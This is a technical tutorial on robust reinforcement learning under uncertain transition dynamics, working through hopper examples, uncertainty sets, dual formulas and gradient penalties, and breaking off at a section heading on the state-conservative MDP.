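# Robust reinforcement learning under uncertain transition dynamics: worst cases, state perturbations and gradient penalties

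## Value functions and the problem of changed dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Robots are often trained in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. But the real robot's weight, friction and motor strength seldom match the simulator's exactly. Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still works despite these differences.

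A standard test case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It earns reward for forward speed, and a fall ends the run. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained three hopper policies, with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and tested each over a range of masses. Each hopper fell over when it tried to move forward with a torso mass that differed even slightly from the one used in its training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported a similar problem with friction. Its simulated robots earned significantly less reward when the friction at test time differed from the friction in training.

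Those results are about ten years old, but newer algorithms have the same problem. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly available hopper policy trained with TD3, a widely used algorithm. On the unmodified hopper it travelled 20.3 metres. Under four changes to the physics, it stayed upright in 62%, 0%, 0% and 100% of runs. The benchmark's changes are of the order of a torso 20% heavier, friction 30% lower, motors 20% weaker or gravity 10% stronger. The exact rates mean little because they come from one policy and one training run, but they show that a policy can stay upright in every run under one change and fall in every run under another.

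### States, actions and values

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, actions a, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability distribution of the next state s′ given the current state and action. For the hopper, the state consists of positions, joint angles and velocities, and the action consists of motor torques. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The nominal kernel, P₀, is the kernel of the training environment or of a model fitted to data.

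A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

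The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a)

and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π picks. The kernel enters this equation in one place only, the expectation over s′.

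A hopper simplified to two states, upright and fallen, shows how strongly a policy's value can depend on the transition probabilities. The hopper earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall, and it stays upright from one step to the next with probability 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.99, V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives V ≈ 50.3. If a heavier torso lowers the probability to 0.95, the same policy is worth 16.8. This drop of four percentage points removes two thirds of the value because the risk of a fall recurs at every step.

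### How soft actor-critic learns

The hopper's real state space is continuous, so nobody can store a value for every state. Actor-critic methods instead use neural networks, with a critic that estimates Q and an actor that serves as the policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, a common choice for continuous control. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) still includes SAC among its library's base algorithms.

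SAC rewards the policy for randomness as well as success by adding the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of action is, and it is weighted by a temperature α. The value of a state is then the average over actions of Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe the version now in general use, which adjusts α during training to keep the average entropy near a preset level.

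Training goes round a loop. The agent acts in the environment and stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay pool. It then draws a batch of old transitions and, for each of them, samples a fresh action a′ from the current policy at s′ and computes a temporal-difference target:

y = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The target y estimates Q(s, a) from one observed reward and the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. A gradient step moves the critic's output for (s, a) towards y by reducing half the squared difference between them. The actor's step then shifts its probabilities towards actions for which Q minus the entropy term is high.

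SAC keeps this circular procedure stable in two ways. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, since a single critic tends to overestimate. It also computes the target with copies of the critics that change more slowly. In the settings of Kuang and colleagues, each update moves the copies' weights 0.5% of the way towards the critics' current weights.

For example, suppose r = 3, the two slow copies give 201 and 205 for the next state and action, and the entropy term adds 0.3. The target is then 3 + 0.99 × (201 + 0.3), or about 202.3. If the critic's current estimate is 200, the update raises it.

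SAC does not represent the transition kernel and learns about the dynamics only from the stored next states s′, which are sampled from P₀. Its critic therefore estimates how well the policy does in the training environment, and nothing in the target lowers that estimate for a state from which a slightly heavier hopper would fall.

Some evidence suggests that the entropy bonus helps anyway. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours, after which it walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs without further training. They credit the randomness of the policy during training. New terrain changes the dynamics, so the result is relevant, but it comes from one robot, and the training did not specify in advance which changes the policy had to handle. In simulation, Kuang and colleagues found that small changes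 of mass and friction did little harm. They chose the range of test conditions so that performance dropped significantly at the ends, which for the hopper were 60% away from the training mass and 30% away from the training friction. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw considerably more brittleness with an older algorithm.

### Three sources of error

A run can return less than the critic predicts because of chance, because the transition kernel was poorly known, or because the kernel has changed. These causes have different remedies, and all three can occur in the two-state hopper.

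Transitions under P₀ are random. A hopper that stays up with probability 0.99 per step will sometimes fall on step 3 and sometimes on step 300, and more data will not make the falls rarer. The expectation in the Bellman equation averages over these outcomes, so the value of 50.3 is correct even though few individual runs return anything close to it.

Ignorance of the kernel arises when someone has to estimate that 0.99 from experience. If 200 steps on the upright hopper contain two falls, the natural estimate is 0.99. But a hopper whose true probability of staying upright is 0.97, and whose value is therefore about 25, would produce two falls or fewer in roughly 6% of such samples. More data does shrink this error. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plan ahead with a learned model of the dynamics. They estimate this ignorance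 by training several networks and taking the largest distance between any two predictions of the next state. When that distance passes a threshold, they cut the simulated trajectory short. Without this cut-off, their planner did worse on Reacher, a simulated arm, than the policy it was supposed to improve.

The kernel can also change after training. If someone bolts a battery to the torso, or the floor is wet, a transition probability of 0.99 can become 0.95. No amount of data from the old environment helps with this. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the gap between simulator and reality, and test environments that drift over time, among the causes of such mismatches.

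Wei and colleagues write the next state as f_θ(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the action, w noise that the simulator draws afresh at each step, and θ the physics, which stays fixed through the run. This notation separates random noise, represented by w, from a change in the transition kernel, represented by a change in θ. Rajeswaran and colleagues add a probability distribution over parameters such as torso mass, ground friction and joint damping, which expresses the designer's belief about them. They also test their policies under physical differences that the distribution does not model.

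In practice, ignorance of the dynamics and change in them are hard to separate. The designers of a simulator know its kernel exactly but do not know the robot's. Either way, the policy will run under a kernel other than P₀, so it has to be prepared beforehand. Domain randomisation trains it across many randomly drawn physical settings, while the robust MDP approach trains it against the worst kernel in a stated uncertainty set.

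The importance of changed dynamics relative to noisy sensors or delayed commands depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested two robust algorithms under several disturbances, separately and together, on the hopper and on Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. Changed dynamics harmed performance the most in both tasks. However, both algorithms were designed to handle disturbed observations, which biases the comparison somewhat.

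### Measuring a change

Saying that a policy should withstand small changes requires a way to measure the size of a change. The methods that follow use one measure for states and another for distributions of states.

The gradient of V with respect to the state, written ∇V(s), lists the rate at which V changes as each coordinate of s changes while the others stay fixed. If the state shifts by a small δ, V changes by about ∇V(s) · δ, the sum over coordinates of each rate times the shift in that coordinate.

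The gradient describes V around one state. The Lipschitz constant is a bound for the whole function, the smallest number L for which

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

If the value drops from 50 to 0 as the torso tilts by a further 0.1 units, L is at least 500, even if V is almost flat everywhere else.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, the 2-norm is straight-line length, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute coordinate. The vector (3, −4) has size 7 in the 1-norm, 5 in the 2-norm and 4 in the maximum norm. A hopper's state mixes angles with velocities, so its norm depends on the units used. Kuang and colleagues first rescale each coordinate by its mean and standard deviation.

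Every norm has a dual norm, which is the largest linear change that a shift of size 1 can cause:

‖g‖* = max of g · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

For a gradient g = (3, −4), the answer depends on which norm limits the shift.

| Norm that limits the shift | Shift of size 1 that raises V most | Change in V | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | (1, −1) | 7 | 1-norm |
| 2-norm | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 2-norm |
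| 1-norm | (0, −1) | 4 | Maximum norm |

The maximum norm lets every coordinate shift by the full limit, so the changes in V add up and give the 1-norm of the gradient. If the 1-norm limits the shift instead, the coordinates share a single limit, and putting the whole shift into the steepest coordinate raises V most. The opposite shifts lower V by the same amounts, and those are the ones that matter for robustness. Kuang and colleagues choose the maximum norm because it treats the disturbance in each coordinate as independent of the rest.

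For distributions the measure is the Wasserstein distance. Think of a probability distribution as piles of sand on a line, with half the sand at position 0 and half at position 4. The task is to turn it into another distribution, with half at 1 and half at 6. Moving the first pile from 0 to 1 and the second from 4 to 6 costs ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, if cost is mass times distance. Sending the first pile to 6 and the second back to 1 would cost 4.5. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the cost of the cheapest plan, here 1.5. For a general order p,

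W_p(μ, ν) = (the least total of mass × distanceᵖ over all plans)^(1/p).

Order 2 gives √(½ × 1 + ½ × 4) ≈ 1.58 for the same piles. Higher orders give long moves more weight, and as p grows the result approaches 2, the longest move in the plan.

An optimal transport distance depends on how far probability mass moves, so a kernel under which the hopper lands a millimetre from its usual spot is closer to the nominal kernel than one under which it lands a metre away. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, compares probabilities point by point and, as Herremans and colleagues note, needs distributions that overlap. If each kernel puts all its mass on a single point, the divergence does not distinguish a millimetre shift from a metre shift.

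### From the worst kernel to a penalty

Kuang and colleagues join these parts into a chain. It begins with the worst kernel, the one within a given Wasserstein distance of P₀ that has the lowest expected next value. Finding it means searching a space of distributions with infinitely many dimensions, so they put the worst nearby state in its place. The agent draws s′ from P₀ as usual, and the update uses the lowest value among all states within a distance ε of s′. Even that search is expensive when every update needs one. They therefore swap V around s′ for its linear approximation, whose minimum over the ball has a closed form under the maximum norm. The search then shrinks to a penalty on the gradient, and the value of the next state, V(s′), becomes

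V(s′) − ε ‖∇V(s′)‖₁.

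## The worst case over transition laws

Scoring a policy by its return under the worst kernel predates deep reinforcement learning. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the approach for problems with discrete states, motivated by errors in estimated transition probabilities. Planners estimated these probabilities from past data and then computed the best policy as if the estimates were true, so small errors could make that policy perform badly.

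A robust MDP replaces the single kernel P₀ by an uncertainty set 𝒰 of kernels, usually all those within some radius of P₀. The aim is to find

max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The designer chooses the policy π first. An imaginary adversary, who knows π, then picks the kernel from a set 𝒰 that gives π the lowest return. For the two-state hopper, let 𝒰 contain every kernel that keeps it upright with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The worst kernel uses 0.95 at every step, so the policy's robust value is 16.8, compared with 50.3 under the nominal kernel.

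### Rectangularity

The hopper's adversary sets only one probability. In a larger problem it sets a distribution for every state and action, and the difficulty depends on whether one choice restricts the others. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if it has a separate part 𝒰(s, a) for every state-action pair and the adversary may combine any member of one part with any member of another. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report that preceded the journal paper, Iyengar (2002) describes this as a form of independence in which the adversary's current choice does not limit its later ones.

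Real physical systems often lack this independence. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then slide through a narrow gap, and the friction is unknown. With high friction, it succeeds on the ramp with probability 0.9 and in the gap with probability 0.8. With low friction, the probabilities are 0.8 on the ramp and 0.9 in the gap. Either way, it completes the course with probability 0.72. A rectangular set lets the adversary use low friction on the ramp and high friction in the gap, which lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a value that no single level of friction produces.

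A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose transition laws independently for each state but not for each action. The adversary must then divide one budget among a state's actions, and the agent can gain by choosing at random. Suppose two actions are each worth 10 and the adversary can take off 4 in total. An agent that always takes the same action gets 6, while one that tosses a coin gets 8 on average, however the adversary divides the 4. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary could take 4 off each action, so the coin would not help. Iyengar proved that deterministic policies are sufficient in that case.

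Some versions of the theory also let the adversary change the kernel from one step to the next. For a policy that stays the same over time, this does not lower the worst-case discounted value, because some fixed kernel in a rectangular set already attains the minimum (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*).

### The robust Bellman operator

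In return for the extra pessimism, rectangularity makes it possible to find the worst case one step at a time. The kernels that the adversary uses later do not affect the first transition, and its first choice does not restrict the later ones. It can therefore minimise the return from each possible next state first, which gives the robust value V(s′). Then it picks the distribution over next states with the lowest average of those values. For a policy π this gives the update

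(𝒯V)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ min E_p[V(s′)]], with the minimum over p in 𝒰(s, a).

The robust Bellman operator 𝒯 differs from the ordinary Bellman update only in the inner minimisation. To search for the best policy as well, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum. Proving that the solution to an equation of this kind is the robust value requires rectangularity. Iyengar pointed out that an earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui had given such an equation without this proof.

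Repeated updates converge because 𝒯 is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two value functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose U and V differ by at most d in every state. Their averages under any one distribution p, E_p[U] and E_p[V], then differ by at most d. Let p* be the distribution in 𝒰(s, a) with the lowest average of U. The lowest average of V is at most V's average under p*, which is at most d above the lowest average of U. Exchanging U and V gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most d, even if different distributions attain them. Multiplying by γ turns d into γd, the rewards cancel, and averaging or maximizing over actions cannot increase the difference.

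Exactly one function therefore satisfies V = 𝒯V, and the updates approach it from any starting guess. On the hopper, updates starting from 0 give 1, 1.94, 2.83 and eventually 16.8.

The proof depends on the discount factor γ. In *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) study agents that maximise the average reward per step, where there is no discount factor. They recover a contraction only by building a special measure of distance between value functions, and they assume conditions that make the long-run average independent of the starting state.

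### Coupled uncertainty sets

Without rectangularity, the problem no longer splits into steps. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that for general convex uncertainty sets, even evaluating one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

As Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the proof starts from integer programs, a family of hard problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers. It turns an integer program with m constraints into a robust MDP whose uncertainty set has m linear constraints, so a fast method for solving such MDPs would also solve integer programs. The ramp and the gap give some idea of the difficulty. If both have the same friction, the adversary cannot choose their transition probabilities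 separately, and the return of a long task contains products of very many such linked probabilities.

Some coupled sets may be easier to solve. Kumar and colleagues consider a single ball around the whole kernel, in which the adversary divides one total budget among all state-action pairs. For most norms the hardness proof does not cover such a ball, and for the 1-norm it leads only to an integer program with one constraint, which is easy to solve. They write the ball as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget, and use this to build algorithms that evaluate a policy. The problem could still be hard for other reasons, and most work still assumes rectangularity.

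### Five uncertainty sets and their formulas

With a rectangular set, each update still contains a minimisation over distributions. Duality turns this into a maximisation over a single number. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists exact formulas for four sets, each containing all distributions q within a radius ρ of the nominal distribution P. The formulas hold when the value function v is continuous on a closed box of states and takes values between 0 and some bound B.

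The total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into q, however far it goes. The worst expected value is

max over τ of E_P[min(v(s′), τ)] − ρ(τ − min v).

The adversary moves probability ρ from the best outcomes, those with values of τ or more, to the worst state anywhere in the state space.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under q of log(q/P). Its formula is

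max over η of −η log E_P[exp(−v(s′)/η)] − ηρ.

The worst-case q multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−v/η), where v is the outcome's value, so probability shifts gradually from high-value outcomes to low-value ones. A larger radius makes the best η smaller, which strengthens this shift.

The chi-square divergence is the average under P of (q/P − 1)². Writing (x)₊ for x when x is positive and for 0 otherwise, the formula is

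max over τ of τ − √((1 + ρ) E_P[(τ − v(s′))₊²]).

This equals the mean of v minus √(ρ × variance of v), as long as the adversary does not need to make any probability negative.

For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the formula is

max over η of E_P[min over y of (v(y) + η‖s′ − y‖)] − ηρ.

Here η is a penalty per unit of distance. The inner minimum moves each next state s′ to the state y with the lowest value after this penalty is added. The later shortcut through shifted states builds on this. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) gives the same formula for order p, with p-th powers of the distance and the radius.

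The R-contamination set needs no dual. With probability 1 − R the next state follows P, and with probability R the adversary chooses it freely. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this set because its worst case is so simple. In terms of rewards it is

(1 − R) E_P[v(s′)] + R min v.

To compare the five, suppose the next value is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so the mean is 9. Let every radius be 0.1.

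For total variation, E_P[min(v, τ)] is 0.9τ for any τ up to 10, so the formula gives 0.9τ − 0.1τ = 0.8τ. The maximum is 8.0, at τ = 10. For KL, the best η is about 8.8, the probability of the bad outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.257, and the worst value is 7.43. For the Wasserstein distance, the worst value also depends on the distance between the two states. If that distance is 2, a radius of 0.1 allows a probability of 0.05 to move to the bad state, which gives 8.5.

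| Uncertainty set | Worst chance of the bad outcome | Worst value at radius 0.1 | Radius at which the worst value is 8.0 | Worst value at radius 0.1 if the good outcome is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| R-contamination | 0.19 | 8.1 | 0.111 | 9.0 |
| KL | 0.257 | 7.43 | 0.044 | 10 |
| Chi-square | 0.195 | 8.05 | 0.111 | 10 |
| Wasserstein, order 1, states 2 apart | 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 |

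Huang and colleagues warn that the same radius can lead to different levels of caution under different measures. Here, a KL radius of 0.044 has the same effect as a total variation radius of 0.1. Changing the units of the states would change the Wasserstein figures but not the others.

The last column is for a modified problem in which the nominal kernel P always leads to the good state, though the bad state still exists. KL and chi-square sets then allow no change, whatever the radius, because both divergences are infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. The adversary can only reweight outcomes that are already possible under P, whereas total variation, contamination and Wasserstein sets let it introduce new ones. This matters for simulators in which the state and action fully determine the next state, because a KL set around such a simulator contains only the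 simulator itself.

A Wasserstein adversary also makes the value function smoother, and so easier to approximate with a neural network. Wang and Blanchet show this with a state x between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step until it reaches 1, with reward only in the upper half. For a suitable discount factor and reward, the value function is √x, which has no Lipschitz constant because it is infinitely steep at 0. A KL set does not change this function because the motion is deterministic. Wang and Blanchet prove that if the rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz, the optimal robust value function under a Wasserstein set of any positive radius δ has a finite Lipschitz constant. Their bound on this constant grows like 1/δ as δ shrinks.

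When the state space is finite and small, these formulas require little computation. Iyengar found that for sets built from statistical confidence regions, the robust problem typically takes more computation than the ordinary one by only a factor logarithmic in the number of states. The formulas are harder to apply in large state spaces because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, contamination requires the minimum of the value function over all states, and KL and related divergences require a separate dual variable for every state.

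Another obstacle is that SAC usually has only one stored next state for each state and action. If that sample replaces P in the KL formula, the best η is 0 and the result is v(s′), with no allowance for worse outcomes, because a single sample has no spread. Algorithms that use the duals therefore need a fitted model of the dynamics or some other information about the spread of next states.

### Where a penalty equals the worst case

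The gradient penalty of Kuang and colleagues approximates a worst case. For some uncertainty sets, a penalty gives the worst case exactly, so there is no inner minimisation to solve.

One such family consists of balls in the p-norm around the nominal probabilities. The adversary adds a vector n of changes to those probabilities, with ‖n‖_p ≤ β. The changes have to sum to zero, since the new probabilities must still sum to one. Subtracting a constant ω from every value therefore leaves n · v as it was, and the adversary can exploit only the differences between values. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, prove that the worst expected value is

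E_P[v] − β κ_q(v), where κ_q(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω‖_q and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity κ measures how spread out the values are. For p = 1 it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. For p = 2 it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. In the example with values 10 and 0, κ is 5 for p = 1. A total variation radius of 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.2, because the 1-norm counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The penalty is then 1 and the worst value is 8.0, which matches the dual formula.

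The result assumes a radius small enough that no probability becomes negative. This is a serious restriction in a large state space, because most states can't be reached in one step from any one state and so already have probability zero. Kumar and colleagues handle this by keeping the probabilities of impossible transitions at zero. The penalty stays exact, but an outcome that was certain also stays certain, as it does under KL.

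Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst kernel in these balls is a rank-one perturbation of the nominal kernel. The adversary moves probability between next states in the same pattern from every state and action, and only the size of the shift varies. A change in mass or friction seems unlikely to do this.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, had earlier proved a similar equivalence for s-rectangular balls, with uncertain rewards as well as uncertain transitions. With radius α_r for the rewards and α_P for the transitions, the robust value solves an ordinary Bellman equation that subtracts

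‖π(· | s)‖ × (α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖)

in every state. They call this twice regularised because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The first factor is smallest when the policy spreads its choices evenly, which is the advantage of the coin toss in the earlier example.

The penalty can greatly reduce computation. On a grid of 25 cells, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving the minimisation at each update. Both methods gave the same values.

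Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a flaw in the uncertainty set used by Derman and colleagues. The set does not require the changes in probability to sum to zero, so it includes "kernels" whose probabilities do not sum to one. As a result, the penalty depends on the size of the values instead of their spread. For the values 10 and 0 and a 2-norm radius of 0.1, the penalty is 1.0 and the corrected one is 0.71. If both values rise by 100, the first penalty grows to 14.9, while the corrected one correctly stays at 0.71 because the adversary has no more to gain than before. The proof that the twice-regularised update is a contraction also needs a very small radius, below about 0.002 for γ = 0.99 and 25 states.

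The reward half of the equivalence helps to interpret SAC's entropy bonus. Derman and colleagues show that when only the rewards are uncertain, regularising the policy is the same as preparing for the worst reward in a set. For an entropy bonus with temperature 1, that set depends on the policy and contains only rewards that exceed the nominal reward by at least log(1/π(a | s)). Even the worst of these is better than the training reward, so this equivalence does not explain why the legged robot coped with slopes and steps. Derman and colleagues also mention work by Eysenbach and Levine that connects entropy to changed transitions, but that connection is weaker than an equivalence and holds only for particular sets.

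Zhou and colleagues designed an uncertainty set to suit a linear critic, V(s) = w · ψ(s), where ψ(s) is a vector of state features whose first entry is always 1. They measure the distance between two distributions with an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between the distributions in the expected value of any function from a chosen class. Total variation and the order-1 Wasserstein distance are integral probability metrics with different function classes. Zhou and colleagues use the functions ξ · ψ(s) with ‖ξ‖ ≤ 1, which have the same form as the critic.

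With the 2-norm, the distance between two distributions is then the length of the difference between their average feature vectors. An adversary with radius δ can shift the average features by at most δ, and the shift that lowers V most points directly against the weights. The worst expected value is

E_P[V(s′)] − δ‖w‖,

where the norm leaves out the first weight, since no change of distribution can alter the average of a constant. The penalty needs no search over states and no dual variable, and a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the whole expression.

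When the features are 1 and the coordinates of the state, the penalty becomes a gradient penalty. For example, if V = 5 + 3s₁ − 4s₂, the weights (3, −4) are the gradient of V, and with δ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the 1-norm bounds ξ instead, each coordinate of the average next state can shift by up to δ, and the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which equals ε‖∇V‖₁ with ε = δ. The gradient penalty therefore involves no approximation of the value function when the critic is linear in the state.

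The proof allows the adversary to use negative probabilities as long as they sum to one. This introduces no error if δ is small and the nominal kernel gives every state a positive probability. For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues penalise all the critic's parameters except the last bias, by analogy with the linear case, but no theorem equates this penalty with a worst case.

### How much caution

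A common objection to worst-case training is that it produces overly cautious policies. To illustrate the lost reward, suppose the hopper has a fast gait with a reward of 1 per step and a careful gait with a reward of 0.7, and both keep it upright with probability 0.99 under the nominal kernel. The adversary can lower that probability by ρ for the fast gait but only by ρ/4 for the careful one.

| Gait | Value if nothing changes | Worst value at ρ = 0.01 | Worst value at ρ = 0.04 |
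|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50.3 | 33.6 | 16.8 |
| Careful | 35.2 | 31.3 | 23.5 |

The robust choice switches to the careful gait at a radius ρ of about 0.013. Setting ρ = 0.04 raises the guaranteed value from 16.8 to 23.5, but gives up 30% of the return if the physics match those in training.

The usual reply is to choose the radius carefully. At radius zero the robust MDP is the ordinary one, and the designer can enlarge the set only as far as the plausible changes require. When the uncertainty comes from limited data, the designer can use statistics to set the radius. Iyengar builds uncertainty sets from confidence regions, which contain the true kernel with a probability the designer chooses and shrink as data accumulates. For example, if the hopper falls twice in 200 steps, the 95% likelihood-ratio interval for the probability of staying upright has a lower end of about 0.969, which gives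 a robust value of about 25. With 20 falls in 2,000 steps, the lower end is about 0.985 and the robust value is about 40.

This method does not work for changes that happen after training, such as the bolted-on battery. Huang and colleagues treat the radius as a model parameter for how much protection the designer wants, separate from any statistical error in the nominal kernel. The designer has to choose it from knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, or by testing several values.

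Changing the radius can't correct the shape of the set either. The 2025 paper by Kumar and colleagues compares a ball-shaped coupled set with the smallest rectangular set around it. In two dimensions this is a circle inside a square, and the circle fills 79% of the area. In ten dimensions the ball fills only 0.25% of the box, and the rest of the volume lies in the corners, where many transitions are at their extremes together. A rectangular adversary ends up in a corner because it takes the worst option at every state and action at once. The volumes alone would be weak evidence that the shape matters, because a worst case is a single point and could lie anywhere in the set.

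A smaller radius cannot remove those corners without also removing changes that can happen. For the robot on the ramp and in the gap, the true worst case is 0.72 and the rectangular one is 0.64. To raise the rectangular worst case to 0.72, the designer would have to exclude success probabilities below about 0.85 at each stage. But a probability of 0.8 does occur on the ramp when friction is low and in the gap when it is high.

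## Turning uncertain transitions into shifted next states

A KL set around SAC's single stored next state leaves the adversary nothing to change. A Wasserstein set does leave something, because its dual formula works on the states themselves. For order p and radius ε, and with λ for the penalty on distance, the worst expected next value is

max over λ ≥ 0 of E[min over s′ of (V(s′) + λ d(s′, s̃)ᵖ)] − λεᵖ, with s̃ drawn from P₀(· | s, a).

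Here s̃ is the next state the nominal kernel produces, s′ is the state the adversary replaces it with, and d is the distance between them.

### Paying to move a state

The adversary may move each sampled s̃ anywhere in the state space, but it must add the penalty λd(s′, s̃)ᵖ to the value it reaches, so a move is worthwhile only if it lowers V by more than the penalty. When λ is 0, every sample moves to the state with the lowest V, and when λ is very large, the samples hardly move. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the same structure in supervised learning, where the adversary replaces each data point with its worst penalised perturbation.

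Every λ ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on the worst case. Take any distribution q in the uncertainty set, and the plan for moving P₀'s mass onto q that has the smallest average distance E[d(s′, s̃)ᵖ]. This average is at most εᵖ, so adding λ(E[d(s′, s̃)ᵖ] − εᵖ) to the expected value under q cannot raise it. Letting the adversary choose s′ for each s̃ to minimize the sum cannot raise it either, and the result is the expression inside the maximum. A theorem by Blanchet and Murthy (2019) shows that the maximum over λ equals the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang et al., 2020) points out that this helps in practice because it replaces a search over infinitely many dimensions with a search over λ and one state per sample.

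If V lies between 0 and B, the search for the best multiplier λ can stop at B/εᵖ, because the expression is negative for any larger λ and at least 0 at λ = 0. The best λ also measures how sensitive the worst expected value is to the budget εᵖ. If the budget rises slightly, that value falls by about λ times the increase.

Where V is smooth, the adversary moves each sample down the gradient. For order 2, the sample moves a distance of ‖∇V‖/(2λ), with the gradient taken at the destination, so a sample on a slope three times as steep moves about three times as far. For any order p > 1, the distance is proportional to ‖∇V‖^(1/(p − 1)). When p is large, this exponent is close to 0, so all samples on a slope move nearly the same distance.

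Hou and colleagues use such a rule in their algorithm and adjust the penalty weight during training. The weight should rise when the average size of the moves exceeds the limit, and fall when it is below the limit. Because they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, their adversary should climb the gradient. However, their printed formula for the move has a minus sign, which is worth checking before implementing it.

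### From a price to a ball

Kuang and colleagues start from the same dual but have only one stored next state for each update. They replace the expectation over s̃ by that sample, which gives the target

r + γ max over λ ≥ 0 of min over s′ of [V(s′) + λ(d(s′, s̃)ᵖ − εᵖ)].

This has the form of a Lagrange dual, a standard device in optimisation that replaces a hard limit by a price for exceeding it. The corresponding problem with a hard limit is to minimise V(s′) over all states with d(s′, s̃)ᵖ ≤ εᵖ, that is, over the state ball of radius ε around s̃. Kuang and colleagues assume that V and dᵖ are convex functions of s′. The two problems then have the same answer, and the target becomes

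r + γ min over s′ in B_ε(s̃) of V(s′), where B_ε(s̃) = {s′ : d(s′, s̃) ≤ ε}.

V must be convex because the budget limits only the average transport cost, so the adversary can split a sample's probability between a near state and a far one. If V is convex, splitting gives the adversary no advantage. Moving all the probability to the midpoint of the two states has a transport cost no higher than that of an even split, and V at the midpoint is no higher than its average over the two states. The same holds for uneven splits, with the weighted average of the states in place of the midpoint. Without convexity, splitting can lower the expected value below the value of V at any state in the ball.

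Kuang and colleagues write ε in several places where it should be εᵖ, including in the condition for the ball that this step produces. The two are equal for order p = 1. For p = 2 and ε = 0.005, the value they use in training, the condition d² ≤ ε gives a ball of radius 0.071, about 14 times too wide. Their later definition, d ≤ ε, is correct.

Value functions are seldom convex. Kuang and colleagues note that convexity can hold when rewards, transitions and policies are linear and deterministic and the task has a finite horizon, but they do not claim it holds in general. The hopper's value function, for example, is not convex, because the value is high while the hopper is upright and drops as it tilts to either side. They still use the state ball, arguing that any change in the transition law affects the agent only through the states it reaches later. From here on, the ball is a modelling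 choice that the dual motivates but does not imply.

### The state-conservative MDP

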